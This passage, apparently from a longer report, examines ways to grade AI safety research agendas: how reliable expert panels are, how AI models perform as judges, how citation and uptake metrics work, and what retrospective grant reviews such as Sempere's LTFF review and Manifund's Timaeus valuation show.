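Reviewers of research often disagree. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found essentially no agreement. Two reviewers' scores for the same application differed about as much as scores for different applications. However, all 25 applications were good enough to have eventually won funding, so the result doesn't show that the reviewers would have failed to recognize a bad one.

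NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice tested its own reviewers by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached different accept-or-reject decisions on 26% of these papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. Because the conference rejects most papers, even two committees that each accepted a random 23% would disagree on only 35%. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues, who ran the 2021 experiment, concluded that rerunning the review would change about half of the list of accepted papers. They also found that accepting a smaller share of papers would make the decisions more arbitrary.

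Together, these results suggest that a panel is better at rejecting poor agendas than at ranking good ones. UK AISI's first pass, in which it turned down seven of every eight applications, was therefore probably easier than choosing among the last 101. But when a few agendas account for most of the value, the differences among the top agendas matter most, and reviewers seem least likely to agree on those.

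### How many raters a panel needs

Adding raters makes the average score more stable, because their individual quirks tend to cancel out. Psychologists measure this stability as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals which raters see in common. The rest comes from individual raters' moods, misreadings and private enthusiasms. If one rater has a reliability of r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

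reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose a single rater has a reliability of 0.2. Four raters then have a reliability of (4 × 0.2) / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5. Ten have a reliability of 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71.

Reliability can also be expressed as how often panels agree. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two independent panels with reliability R will prefer the same one of two proposals with probability ½ + arcsin(R)/π.

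| Raters on each panel | Reliability | How often two such panels agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 80% |

The benefit of adding raters diminishes quickly. Going from one rater to four raises agreement by 11 percentage points, while going from ten to sixteen raises it by five.

The initial agreement of 53% in TASTE is lower than anything in the table, and would correspond to a single-rater reliability of about 0.1. Four such raters together would have a reliability of 0.31, and ten would have 0.53. The conversion is rough because the scores are whole numbers and the comparisons leave out ties, but it implies that a panel of four working separately would produce a rather unreliable ranking.

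The study by Baig and colleagues is too small to show whether averaging works. When they averaged the first scores of two discussion partners, agreement with outsiders was 57%, compared with 59% for one confident researcher alone. This doesn't contradict the formula, because at such low reliability, averaging two people's scores should raise their agreement with a third person's by only a point or two, and the test had just 44 comparisons. The study does suggest that discussing a proposal can add something that averaging two scores doesn't.

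Large panels use a lot of expert time. Each researcher in TASTE spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, so four researchers spent about 40 minutes per proposal in total. At that rate, a first pass through 800 applications would take 533 hours, or about 13 working weeks. With ten raters per application, it would take 1,333 hours. Ten minutes is also hardly enough to evaluate a plan that will occupy a team for years.

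A program with a few dozen alumni teams could review each agenda far more carefully. If ten reviewers each spent three hours on each of 20 agendas, the review would take 600 hours. The program could reduce this by starting with three reviewers per agenda and bringing in the other seven only if the grade would affect a decision, so that they don't spend time on clear failures.

### AI models as judges

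A reliable AI judge would remove most of this cost, but AI models did poorly on TASTE. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the recorded preference 60% of the time, and the others all scored within the range that guessing could produce. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's lead over chance is narrow.

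The researchers had an advantage in this comparison because they had discussed each proposal with a colleague, while the models judged alone. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% on its lowest effort setting and 60% on its highest.

Many of the errors had identifiable causes. Some models changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, even though they had access to the instructions telling human raters to ignore this. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

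The models seem to have been weakest at judging importance. Baig and colleagues asked five of the leading models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated better with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), yet novelty had almost no weight in the models' own choices.

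Baig and colleagues report that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents.

These results don't reflect a general inability to do research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems and measured how well they designed experiments and learned from the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the models didn't have to decide whether a problem was worth solving, and each experiment gave them feedback that a judge of proposals doesn't get.

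Political science shows a similar divide. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

For now, a panel could sensibly have AI models search for earlier work, point out confusing passages and criticize experimental designs. Those tasks address several of the reasons human reviewers disagree. Letting the models decide which agendas matter would be much harder to justify. The models may be right about importance and the ten researchers wrong, since TASTE measures agreement with people and has no independent record of which proposals were better. But a program would need other evidence before relying on that possibility.

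### Conflicts and shared assumptions

The researchers who judged proposals in TASTE had little to gain from their scores, because the proposals were anonymous and written by AI, so no colleague's job depended on them. Reviewers of real agendas would often know the founders. TASTE recruited its judges from MATS and Constellation. A panel on AI safety agendas might well do the same, and both organizations would have an interest in how their alumni's agendas scored. Other likely reviewers work for funders that have already backed the team behind an agenda, or for groups that compete with that team for staff.

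Reviewers with conflicts of interest usually declare them and withdraw from the cases involved. In a field this small, that can exclude the people who know most about a topic. A program could instead let these reviewers answer factual questions, such as whether anyone has tried a method before, and leave the scoring to others. Removing names from the proposals helps less, since specialists can often guess who wrote an agenda from its content. It would also prevent the panel from assessing the team.

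Shared assumptions are harder to deal with, because they increase agreement. The Spearman-Brown formula treats everything that raters have in common as a real difference between proposals, including their common mistakes. Suppose a fifth of the variation in each rater's scores is common to all raters, with half of that fifth reflecting merit and half reflecting what is fashionable in the field. The average score of ten raters will still have a reliability of 0.71, but merit will account for only 36% of its variation. Adding more raters can never raise that figure above 50%.

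Reviewers from other fields can reduce this problem, provided that they don't share the same fashions. UK AISI's grants went to mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, among others, and judging such work would require a similar range of expertise. But outsiders know less about what AI safety researchers have already tried, and may disagree more with the other reviewers. Since lower agreement on a mixed panel could be a good sign, agreement is an incomplete measure of a panel's quality, and it is separate from how well the panel's scores match later results.

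The way a panel combines its scores also matters when a few agendas are worth far more than the rest. An agenda that gets 3, 3, 3 and 3 has the same average as one that gets 5, 5, 1 and 1. The second may be a better bet if the two reviewers who scored it highly saw something the others missed, and unusual agendas are more likely to divide reviewers this way. A five-point scale also can't show that one agenda could be worth thirty times as much as another. Panels could ask reviewers for the probability of a very large success as well as a score, and publish the spread of answers and the reasons for dissent alongside the average.

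Programs could also check how reliable their grades are with little extra work. As NeurIPS did with paper submissions, they could send a tenth of their agendas to a second panel that hasn't seen the first panel's scores, and publish how often the two agree. Readers would then know how seriously to take a small difference between two teams' grades.

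## Grading agendas by later use

Panels have the most trouble ranking strong agendas, and they have to do it before anyone knows how the research will turn out. Evaluators who can wait a few years can instead look at how much researchers outside a team use its work. A researcher who builds on another team's method may lose months if it doesn't work, whereas the judges in TASTE lost nothing if they were wrong. Users also try the method on problems its inventors never considered, so they find faults that no one could have predicted from reading the plan.

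But researchers adopt whatever helps with their own projects, which may do little to reduce risk. They also copy one another. Suppose five groups compare several methods and pick the same one, and another 95 then adopt it because reviewers expect to see it. A hundred groups now use the method, but only five compared it with an alternative.

### Tracing who uses what

| Kind of uptake | Where to look | What can mislead |
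|---|---|---|
| Citations | Bibliographic databases | Authors cite work that they barely used or think is wrong |
| Replications and extensions | Methods sections and appendices | Researchers often don't publish failed replications |
| Tools and datasets in use | Software dependencies, downloads | Many people download a tool and never use it |
| Adoption by AI developers | Reports that accompany new models | Companies choose what to disclose |
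| People moving onto the agenda | Staff lists, publication records | Researchers also follow jobs and money |

A citation may mean only that somebody needed an example for an introduction. A paper that extends an earlier method depends on it much more. Several well-documented examples involve sparse autoencoders, which are small neural networks that translate the activity inside a larger model into a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognize. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to make sparse autoencoders more stable, follows the SAEBench protocol, so a serious flaw in that protocol would affect its results. A citation alone wouldn't show this dependence.

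Adoption by AI developers is fairly easy to trace because, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes, most leading developers publish reports on their safety tests. Some disclose more than others. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek may have run no such tests, or it may not have published the results.

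Evaluators can also track which agendas researchers move to. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists organizations by topic and staff size, and puts the number of full-time technical researchers at 620. Repeating the count every year would show which agendas were gaining researchers. Hugging Face's *Proof of Time*, which describes a benchmark for judgements of scientific ideas, uses changes in researchers' agendas as one of its later signals of value, alongside citations and awards. But headcount also depends on funding. Resolution's $160 million grant will presumably draw researchers to its agenda for some time, whether or not the agenda is working.

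### A library, a website and a benchmark

SAELens is a free software library for training and analyzing sparse autoencoders. According to SAELens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, Joseph Bloom and David Chanin maintain it, and one of its aims is to make safe AI systems easier to create. About two years after the project began, SourcePulse's *SAELens* counted 1,220 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stars are only bookmarks, so they are weak evidence of use. Nous Research's *SAELens* provides better evidence because it describes an optional add-on for the company's AI agent that requires version 6 or later of the library. This doesn't show how many people have installed the add-on.

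Heavy use of SAELens wouldn't show how much the library added. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders are easy to implement with standard software, so many SAELens users could have written their own code. In that case, the library's added value is mostly the time it saves, plus any benefit to the field from results that are easier to compare. Heavy use also wouldn't establish that the underlying method finds anything real. The same paper warns that training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same model and data can produce different concepts.

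Neuronpedia, a website where researchers explore and alter what happens inside AI models, has a longer record of dated evidence. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in 2023 as a game in which players explained what parts of a model do. It collected more than 10,000 explanations, then dropped the game in early 2024 to serve researchers. Neuronpedia first collaborated with Anthropic in June 2025, when Anthropic released a library for tracing some of the steps a model takes towards an answer and Neuronpedia hosted the interactive version. By 2026, Neuronpedia also hosted releases from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Fudan University.

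Those organizations had other places to publish, so their choice of Neuronpedia suggests that they found it useful. Anthropic is not disinterested, however, since it is also one of Neuronpedia's funders. Some of the same people also worked on several of the field's tools. Manifund's page for an early grant to Neuronpedia, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, lists Bloom, then with MATS, as a collaborator, and Lin, Bloom and Chanin all co-wrote SAEBench. An evaluator who treated the links between SAELens, Neuronpedia and SAEBench as three independent endorsements would count some of the same people several times.

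WMDP, published in 2024, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported that the model answered 91% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 87% for Grok 4 and 61% for a human baseline. In chemistry it scored 90%, compared with a human baseline of 43%. xAI wrote that it had added filters for restricted chemical and biological knowledge in response to its tests in these areas.

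Changing a product because of a test is stronger evidence of use than citing the test. WMDP deserves only part of the credit for xAI's filters, because xAI also ran several other biology tests, including one on troubleshooting virology experiments, and might have added the filters anyway. The same report also provides good evidence that xAI found Petri useful. xAI built its automated alignment audit on Petri, even though the tool came from Anthropic, a direct competitor that xAI had no obvious reason to favor.

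High scores also make a benchmark less informative. Grok 4.20 has only 9 percentage points left to gain on the biology questions, and xAI acknowledges that the human baselines probably understate what specialists can do. Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It also found that public benchmarks saturate quickly and have uncertain implications for real risk. Developers may keep reporting a benchmark mainly because it lets them compare new models with old ones. An evaluator should give more weight to a benchmark's use in the years when its results could still have surprised someone.

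### Counting papers across the field

Tracing individual uses takes time, and large datasets offer a quicker start. A 2026 count covers the 55,794 papers that three major machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which hadn't yet taken place. An AI model read each title and abstract and classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety research. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The compilers then searched the full texts for organizations and funders. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appeared in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

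The ranking of organizations depends on who gets credit for joint work. If each paper counts only for the organization that presumably led it, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If each paper counts for every affiliated organization, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The first method favors fellowships, because a program can get credit for a paper that mentions it only in the acknowledgments, while a company must have led the work. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations.

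These counts measure output, so they don't show whether anyone used the papers. They also leave out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much of the field publishes. The dataset contains only nine papers on AI control, although Redwood has advised leading developers on that agenda. The dataset is more useful for finding potential users. The compilers retrieved the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026, and only 150 of those had a known link to a safety organization or funder on their list. If the researchers behind the other 804 took up an agenda, that would be fairly good evidence that it appeals to people beyond its own circle.

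A genealogy of the field, also from 2026, tracks research directions using 323 documented events since 2005 and yearly counts of preprints that match each direction's keywords. Preprints on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers) and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Some of the early work on RLHF came from safety researchers, and it is now a standard way to train commercial chatbots. The genealogy therefore describes RLHF as absorbed into mainstream machine learning, so a list of safety papers could miss much of its later use.

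The keyword counts are rough. Removing the word "interpretability" from one search cut that direction's total severalfold, because the word had also matched a lot of general machine learning work. The number of events mostly reflects how thoroughly the author searched each period. Such data can suggest that a direction is growing, but can't show which team caused the growth.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to Georgetown University, estimated in *Still a drop in the bucket* that researchers released about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023. These averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. ETO had reported a safety average of 33 in *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022. The later average may be lower simply because a surge of new articles hadn't had time to collect citations.

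ETO uses a broad definition of safety that includes bias, explainability and robustness to unusual inputs. Its staff labeled 2,806 articles by hand and used them to develop an automatic classifier. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the classifier misses about 20% of the articles that fit the staff's safety label, and about 27% of the articles it marks as safety research don't fit that label. When other researchers independently labeled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first labels only 75% of the time. ETO's figures also exclude unpublished work and articles without an English title or abstract. ETO normally leaves out papers that set out research agendas, so a team's most influential document might not be counted.

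### Citation velocity

Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so an evaluator may prefer to measure how quickly they arrive. *TastyBench*, a project that tests whether AI models can recognize promising research, uses citation velocity for this. If C is a paper's total citations at time t, its velocity is the rate at which C grows:

V(t) = dC/dt

The project fits a straight line, citations(t) = a + bt, and uses the slope b as the paper's velocity. It applied this method to 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, using the first 15 months after publication.

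Here are three invented papers, with t in months:

| | Month 5 | Month 10 | Month 15 | Fitted line | Velocity per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 20 | 40 | 60 | 0 + 4t | 4 |
| Paper B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 40 + 2t | 2 |
| Paper C | 2 | 7 | 27 | −13 + 2.5t | 2.5 |

Paper B has the most citations, but A has twice its velocity. B attracted a lot of attention at first and much less afterwards. The straight line is misleading for paper C, which gained 20 citations in the last five months, as many as A did. C's velocity is lower than A's only because C started slowly.

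TastyBench acknowledges several problems with its method. Velocity may reflect an author's reputation or access to computing power, and in the paper's sample it was closely related to total citations, so it added little for papers of the same age. The sample was also drawn from published papers with at least 20 citations, which excluded almost anything that had failed. The paper uses velocity because it favors improvements that many other projects can quickly adopt. That suits the paper's aim of measuring what accelerates AI progress, but an evaluator of safety agendas needs to know whether the adopted work made AI safer.

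### Adjusting for topic, year and size

A common correction is to divide a paper's citations by the average for papers on the same topic from the same year:

adjusted score = citations ÷ average for that topic and year

Suppose a paper on a popular topic has 60 citations where the average is 40, and one on a small topic has 12 where the average is 4. Dividing each count by its topic's average gives scores of 1.5 and 3, so the paper with fewer citations scores higher. The result depends on the comparison group. By ETO's averages for 2018 to 2023, a paper with 28 citations is average for AI safety but has 1.75 times the average for AI as a whole, ignoring differences in age. ETO's citation percentiles compare each article with everything published in the same year, which adjusts for age but not for topic.

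This correction removes some of the advantage of working on a crowded topic, but it also removes any information about whether the topic matters, so the best paper on a pointless question gets a high score. On a small topic, one heavily cited paper can distort the average. If one of nine papers has 200 citations and the others have 10 each, the average is about 31, and eight of the nine look like failures. A team that opens a new topic has nobody to compare itself with at first, and later its score falls as its followers' papers raise the average.

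Citation totals for programs also need correcting for size, because each total is the number of papers multiplied by the average citations per paper. ETO's *AI safety* page gives both numbers for 2019 to 2024, and multiplying them gives the totals below.

| Organization | Articles | Citations per article | Total citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90.3 | about 58,300 |
| UC Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | about 34,800 |
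| Tsinghua | 588 | 56.5 | about 33,200 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | about 32,500 |

Carnegie Mellon has 68% more citations than Berkeley, but only 7% more per article. Microsoft has the most citations per article of the four institutions and the fewest in total.

Citation totals also grow with a program's age. A program that produces 50 papers every year, each of which gains 10 citations a year, will have 500 citations after one year, 1,500 after two, 3,000 after three and 5,000 after four. The total is ten times as high after four years as after one, though the research hasn't improved. The total will rise even faster if the program also admits more people each year.

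Citations per paper are better for comparing programs, but a single famous paper can dominate the average. When a few papers account for most of the value, it would be more informative to publish the adjusted score of each team's main papers, including teams whose work nobody cited. Readers could then see whether a program had one success or several.

### Results that leave few traces

Some valuable research leads other people to do less research. If a team shows that a popular approach can't work, dozens of researchers may drop it, and no database records the papers they didn't write. A negative result can still attract citations. *AxBench*, a release from Stanford researchers hosted on Neuronpedia, reports in its subtitle that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" at steering language models. People who work on sparse autoencoders have good reason to cite it, but their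 citations would raise its score whether they accepted the result or were trying to refute it.

Private use is harder to find. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six universities, notes that companies increasingly keep their findings internal. A company could adopt a small team's monitoring method across all its products without telling anyone. The team could ask for a letter or a private reference, but evaluators couldn't easily check it. Agendas that produce public benchmarks will therefore tend to look better than those whose main users are security teams.

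### How late recognition can come

New kinds of research may also take years to attract users. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, measured the delay using more than 660,000 articles published in 2001 across all scientific fields. They treated an article as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. About 89% of articles had no new pairs. They called an article "highly novel" if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

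Wang and colleagues then checked which articles were among the 1% most cited in their field, counting citations over periods of one to 15 years. Highly novel articles were less likely than conventional ones to reach the top 1% over periods shorter than three years. From the fourth year they were more likely to, and after 15 years their odds were 57% higher. Moderately novel articles were at a disadvantage over periods shorter than five years and had a clear advantage only from the ninth year.

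Highly novel work was also riskier. After 15 years, its odds of being among the least cited 10% rather than the middle 80% were 15% higher than those of conventional work. So an evaluator can't assume that a neglected agenda is merely ahead of its time.

Highly novel articles eventually got most of their recognition from other fields. They had 95% higher odds of being among the articles most cited by other fields, but no significant advantage within their own. If AI safety is similar, counting only uptake by other safety researchers would miss much of the value of unusual agendas.

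The exact delays may not carry over to AI safety, where researchers share preprints and code within days, so recognition could come sooner than it did for journal articles in 2001. The study also measured success by citations, so it can show when novel work became popular but not whether it was right. Still, a new team may need a year to publish its first paper. Three years after the team's founding, that paper would have had only two years to attract citations, and highly novel work tended to look worse than average over that period. On the economics site VoxEU, Wang and colleagues recommended using several indicators and looking beyond the usual two or three years.

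### Use that makes AI more capable

Work that started as safety research can end up mainly helping developers build more powerful systems. Researchers promoted sparse autoencoders partly as a way to understand AI models and make them safer. *SAEPO* (2026) uses one in reinforcement learning to help identify which parts of a model's answer contributed to its success. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) applies the technique to a model that simulates fluids and other continuous materials. Both papers count as later use, but the physics paper probably has little effect on AI risk, and better reinforcement learning could make AI systems more capable without making them safer.

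RLHF is harder to grade. It made chatbots more likely to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but it also made them far more useful, which brought in customers and investment. Someone who thinks commercial AI would have grown just as fast without RLHF will count most of its uptake as a success for safety. Someone who thinks RLHF sped up the race to build more powerful systems may consider its net value negative, in which case more uptake should lower its grade.

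Ignoring every use that improves capabilities would be too strict, because developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves their product, and a method has to be deployed to protect anyone. A better approach would be to sample the papers and products that use a team's work, check how each one uses it, and ask what would have happened without it. Fifty papers at 20 minutes each would take about 17 hours. Readers would sometimes disagree about whether a use made AI safer, as panels do about proposals, but they would be judging something that had already happened.

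## Grading agendas through funders' reviews of past grants

A team's funder usually has more information than outsiders who trace the use of the team's work, because they can see only what has been published. The funder has the original proposal, so it can compare what the team did with what it promised. It can also ask about failed experiments, or about a company that has quietly adopted a method. A funder that finds out which of its grants went badly can use that knowledge in its next round.

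Hindsight should also settle some disagreements on expert panels. Experts in TASTE disagreed most often because they had different expectations about facts, and a few years later somebody has usually tried the technique they disagreed about. Reviewers may still disagree about how much the result matters, and a funder reviewing its own grants has a reason to grade them generously.

### Sempere's review of 23 grants

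Nuño Sempere, an outsider, tried retrospective grading in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He looked at the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. The grants supported research and other work, such as videos and community groups. Sempere briefly searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, hoping to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

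| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) |
| Too little information to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%. If success means doing at least as well as expected, 48% of the grants in the table succeeded, accounting for 41% of the money. He found very little about six other grants, and if all of those succeeded too, the rate would be 74% of grants. At first he was inclined to treat missing information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. The fund could have cleared up most of these cases with an email.

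It's also hard to say what success meant. When a reader asked whose expectations he had used, Sempere said he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose the fund had stated for it, or something similarly valuable. A small project that met a modest aim could therefore get a better grade than an ambitious one that fell short but achieved far more. Another commenter pointed out that the table was consistent with a single grant accounting for 99% of the total value, and that this grant could even be one that had fallen short of hopes.

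For the same reason, the success rate is weak evidence of whether the fund took the right amount of risk. Sempere found the rate intuitively disappointing but thought it might be about right for a funder that backs long shots. One commenter's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk.

Sempere published only two of his individual evaluations. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Sempere put the grant in his top category because average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. But he noted that its value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider changes in society. He kept the rest of the evaluations private because a bad grade could distress people or harm their reputations, particularly if it was wrong, and because most of those who failed had probably taken reasonable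 risks.

He did show it to some of the fund's managers, and a few found it at least somewhat useful. The executive director of EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, welcomed the review and wanted to pay for more. He suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that got enough votes from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, whatever it concluded, but worried about giving reviewers a reason to flatter the fund.

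### Few reviews since

Little followed, and a later outside post, *Review of Past Grants*, complained that EA Funds published reports on what it had funded but not on how the grants turned out. In the comments, someone who had looked into this in 2022 said EA Funds had received roughly $50 million and made hundreds of grants without publishing any assessments of the results. When told about Sempere's review, the commenter replied that reviewing two dozen grants from one fund didn't change much. One of that fund's managers said the fund had commissioned some retrospective work but was unhappy with the results.

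The post's main example was a $100,000 grant in 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the post's author couldn't find any trace of the game online. The fund's main evaluator for the grant agreed that it looked bad in retrospect, but said that most early-stage projects of this kind produce nothing. Another manager said that grantees reported on their progress every six months and that this one had probably worked the promised hours. The fund evidently had the information for a systematic review, but its managers were busy with other work.

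People can disagree widely about the value of even a finished product. The same discussion covered an earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips, which had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One commenter thought it had almost no traceable effect on AI safety. The evaluator knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000.

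Outsiders can't review all of a funder's past grants themselves, because many are confidential. According to *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), 25 grantees, who had received a total of $790,251 over 11 months, asked the fund to leave their names out of its reports. Another 13, who had received $529,819, asked for no public report at all.

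Some funders ask their grantees to grade themselves. Scott Alexander, who runs a grants program through his blog, Astral Codex Ten, did so a year after his first round. In *ACX Grants Project Updates*, each grantee gives a score out of 10, where 5 means "about as well as expected". The first project listed, a search for the targets of natural antibiotics, got an 8 from its grantee. By the time of *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, that grantee had sent no further news, and many others hadn't replied either. Some requests had gone to spam folders, but grantees with nothing to show are presumably also slower to answer, so an average of the replies would tend to be too high.

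The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has since closed. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the fund's managers explained that a successor fund would have a new name because the old fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. If so, a review should record who recommended each grant. Otherwise, the review's lessons are lost when those people move on, as several of the fund's managers have.

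### Manifund's 53-fold return

Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, has published more about its results than most funders. It gives budgets to regrantors, who award grants on their own judgement. In 2023 four of them gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues, who planned to spend six months finding out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. This approach studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. The project became Timaeus, which merged into Resolution in 2026.

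Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) works out what that grant would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including about $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors.
2. Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026. Crediting Timaeus with 20% of that gives $32 million.
3. Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives a 53-fold return.
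4. Manifund's $143,000 would therefore have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had budgeted for regranting in all its years so far.

The result depends on the 20%, which Manifund chose as a conservative figure. For any other share:

credited value = $143,000 × (share × $160 million) ÷ $599,700

This equals $5.2 million at a share of 13.6%, so the grant repays the whole budget only if Timaeus deserves more than about 14% of the credit for Resolution's money. The threshold is higher if only the guaranteed $108 million counts, since the rest depends on hiring and computing needs.

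| Timaeus's share of the credit | Full $160 million | Guaranteed $108 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.6 million |
| 14% | $5.3 million | $3.6 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $5.15 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $12.9 million |

With the guaranteed money alone, Manifund's own 20% falls just short of the budget.

A share above 14% is easy to defend because four of the seven founders Resolution named at its launch came from Timaeus. But Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the grant as support for a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK's AI Security Institute. Someone who thinks the funder was mainly backing Irving could reasonably choose a share below 14%.

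The startup comparison also leaves out dilution. A startup that raises more money issues new shares, so its early investors own a smaller part of it. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself every year. If that fraction was 20%, the 2023 funders' stake would have shrunk by a fifth in each of the next three years, to 51% of its original size (0.8³), and the $7.6 million would fall to $3.9 million. Any fraction above about 12% brings the figure below $5.2 million.

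Money for AI safety has also become much easier to get. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about six times as much. Dividing Manifund's 53-fold return by six to adjust for this growth gives about a ninefold return, which would make the original stake worth $1.3 million. This adjustment may be too large, since the larger grant pays for more research, but some of the growth in Timaeus's apparent value comes from growth in its funders' budgets.

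### What a later grant is evidence of

The main problem, which better inputs wouldn't fix, is that the $160 million pays for research that Resolution has yet to do. It reflects Coefficient Giving's opinion of a team's prospects. When it launched, Resolution wrote that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how developers build AI systems at the largest scale. The funding is therefore not evidence that Timaeus's agenda has made AI safer.

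Coefficient Giving's opinion is some evidence of the agenda's quality, because the funder had a lot to lose and knew more about the team than most panels would. But Resolution says that only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmation of the grant. As a grade, the opinion resembles the verdict of a small panel that takes the question unusually seriously.

Later funding is also not fully independent of the earlier grants. Manifund (2025) said that its regrantors' public comments had probably helped Timaeus raise more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another early backer. Hoogland agreed that Manifund's support had played a significant part in winning later grants. Helping a good team raise money is a benefit, but if each funder is reassured by the previous one, several grants may rest on one person's original judgement. *Some fun lessons I learned as a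 junior regrantor* describes a similar reassurance, which the regrantor felt because most of the projects they had been first to fund later received significant money from others.

An earlier Manifund review came closer to grading the research. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) wrote that the first grant to Timaeus would succeed if it showed whether developmental interpretability was a viable agenda. He concluded that it was viable, because the team had published many papers and had apparently confirmed its central idea, that networks go through important sudden changes during training. He said his confidence was low and that he wasn't well placed to judge the agenda's chances. A few specialists could check his conclusion in a week or so, and their report would be better evidence about the agenda than the 53-fold return is.

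Richardson also thought that Timaeus would probably have found other funding, so the main benefit of Manifund's grant was that Timaeus started several months earlier. If so, the grant should get credit only for what those months added, which could be much less than Manifund's 24% share of the money raised in 2023.

### Choosing the successes afterwards

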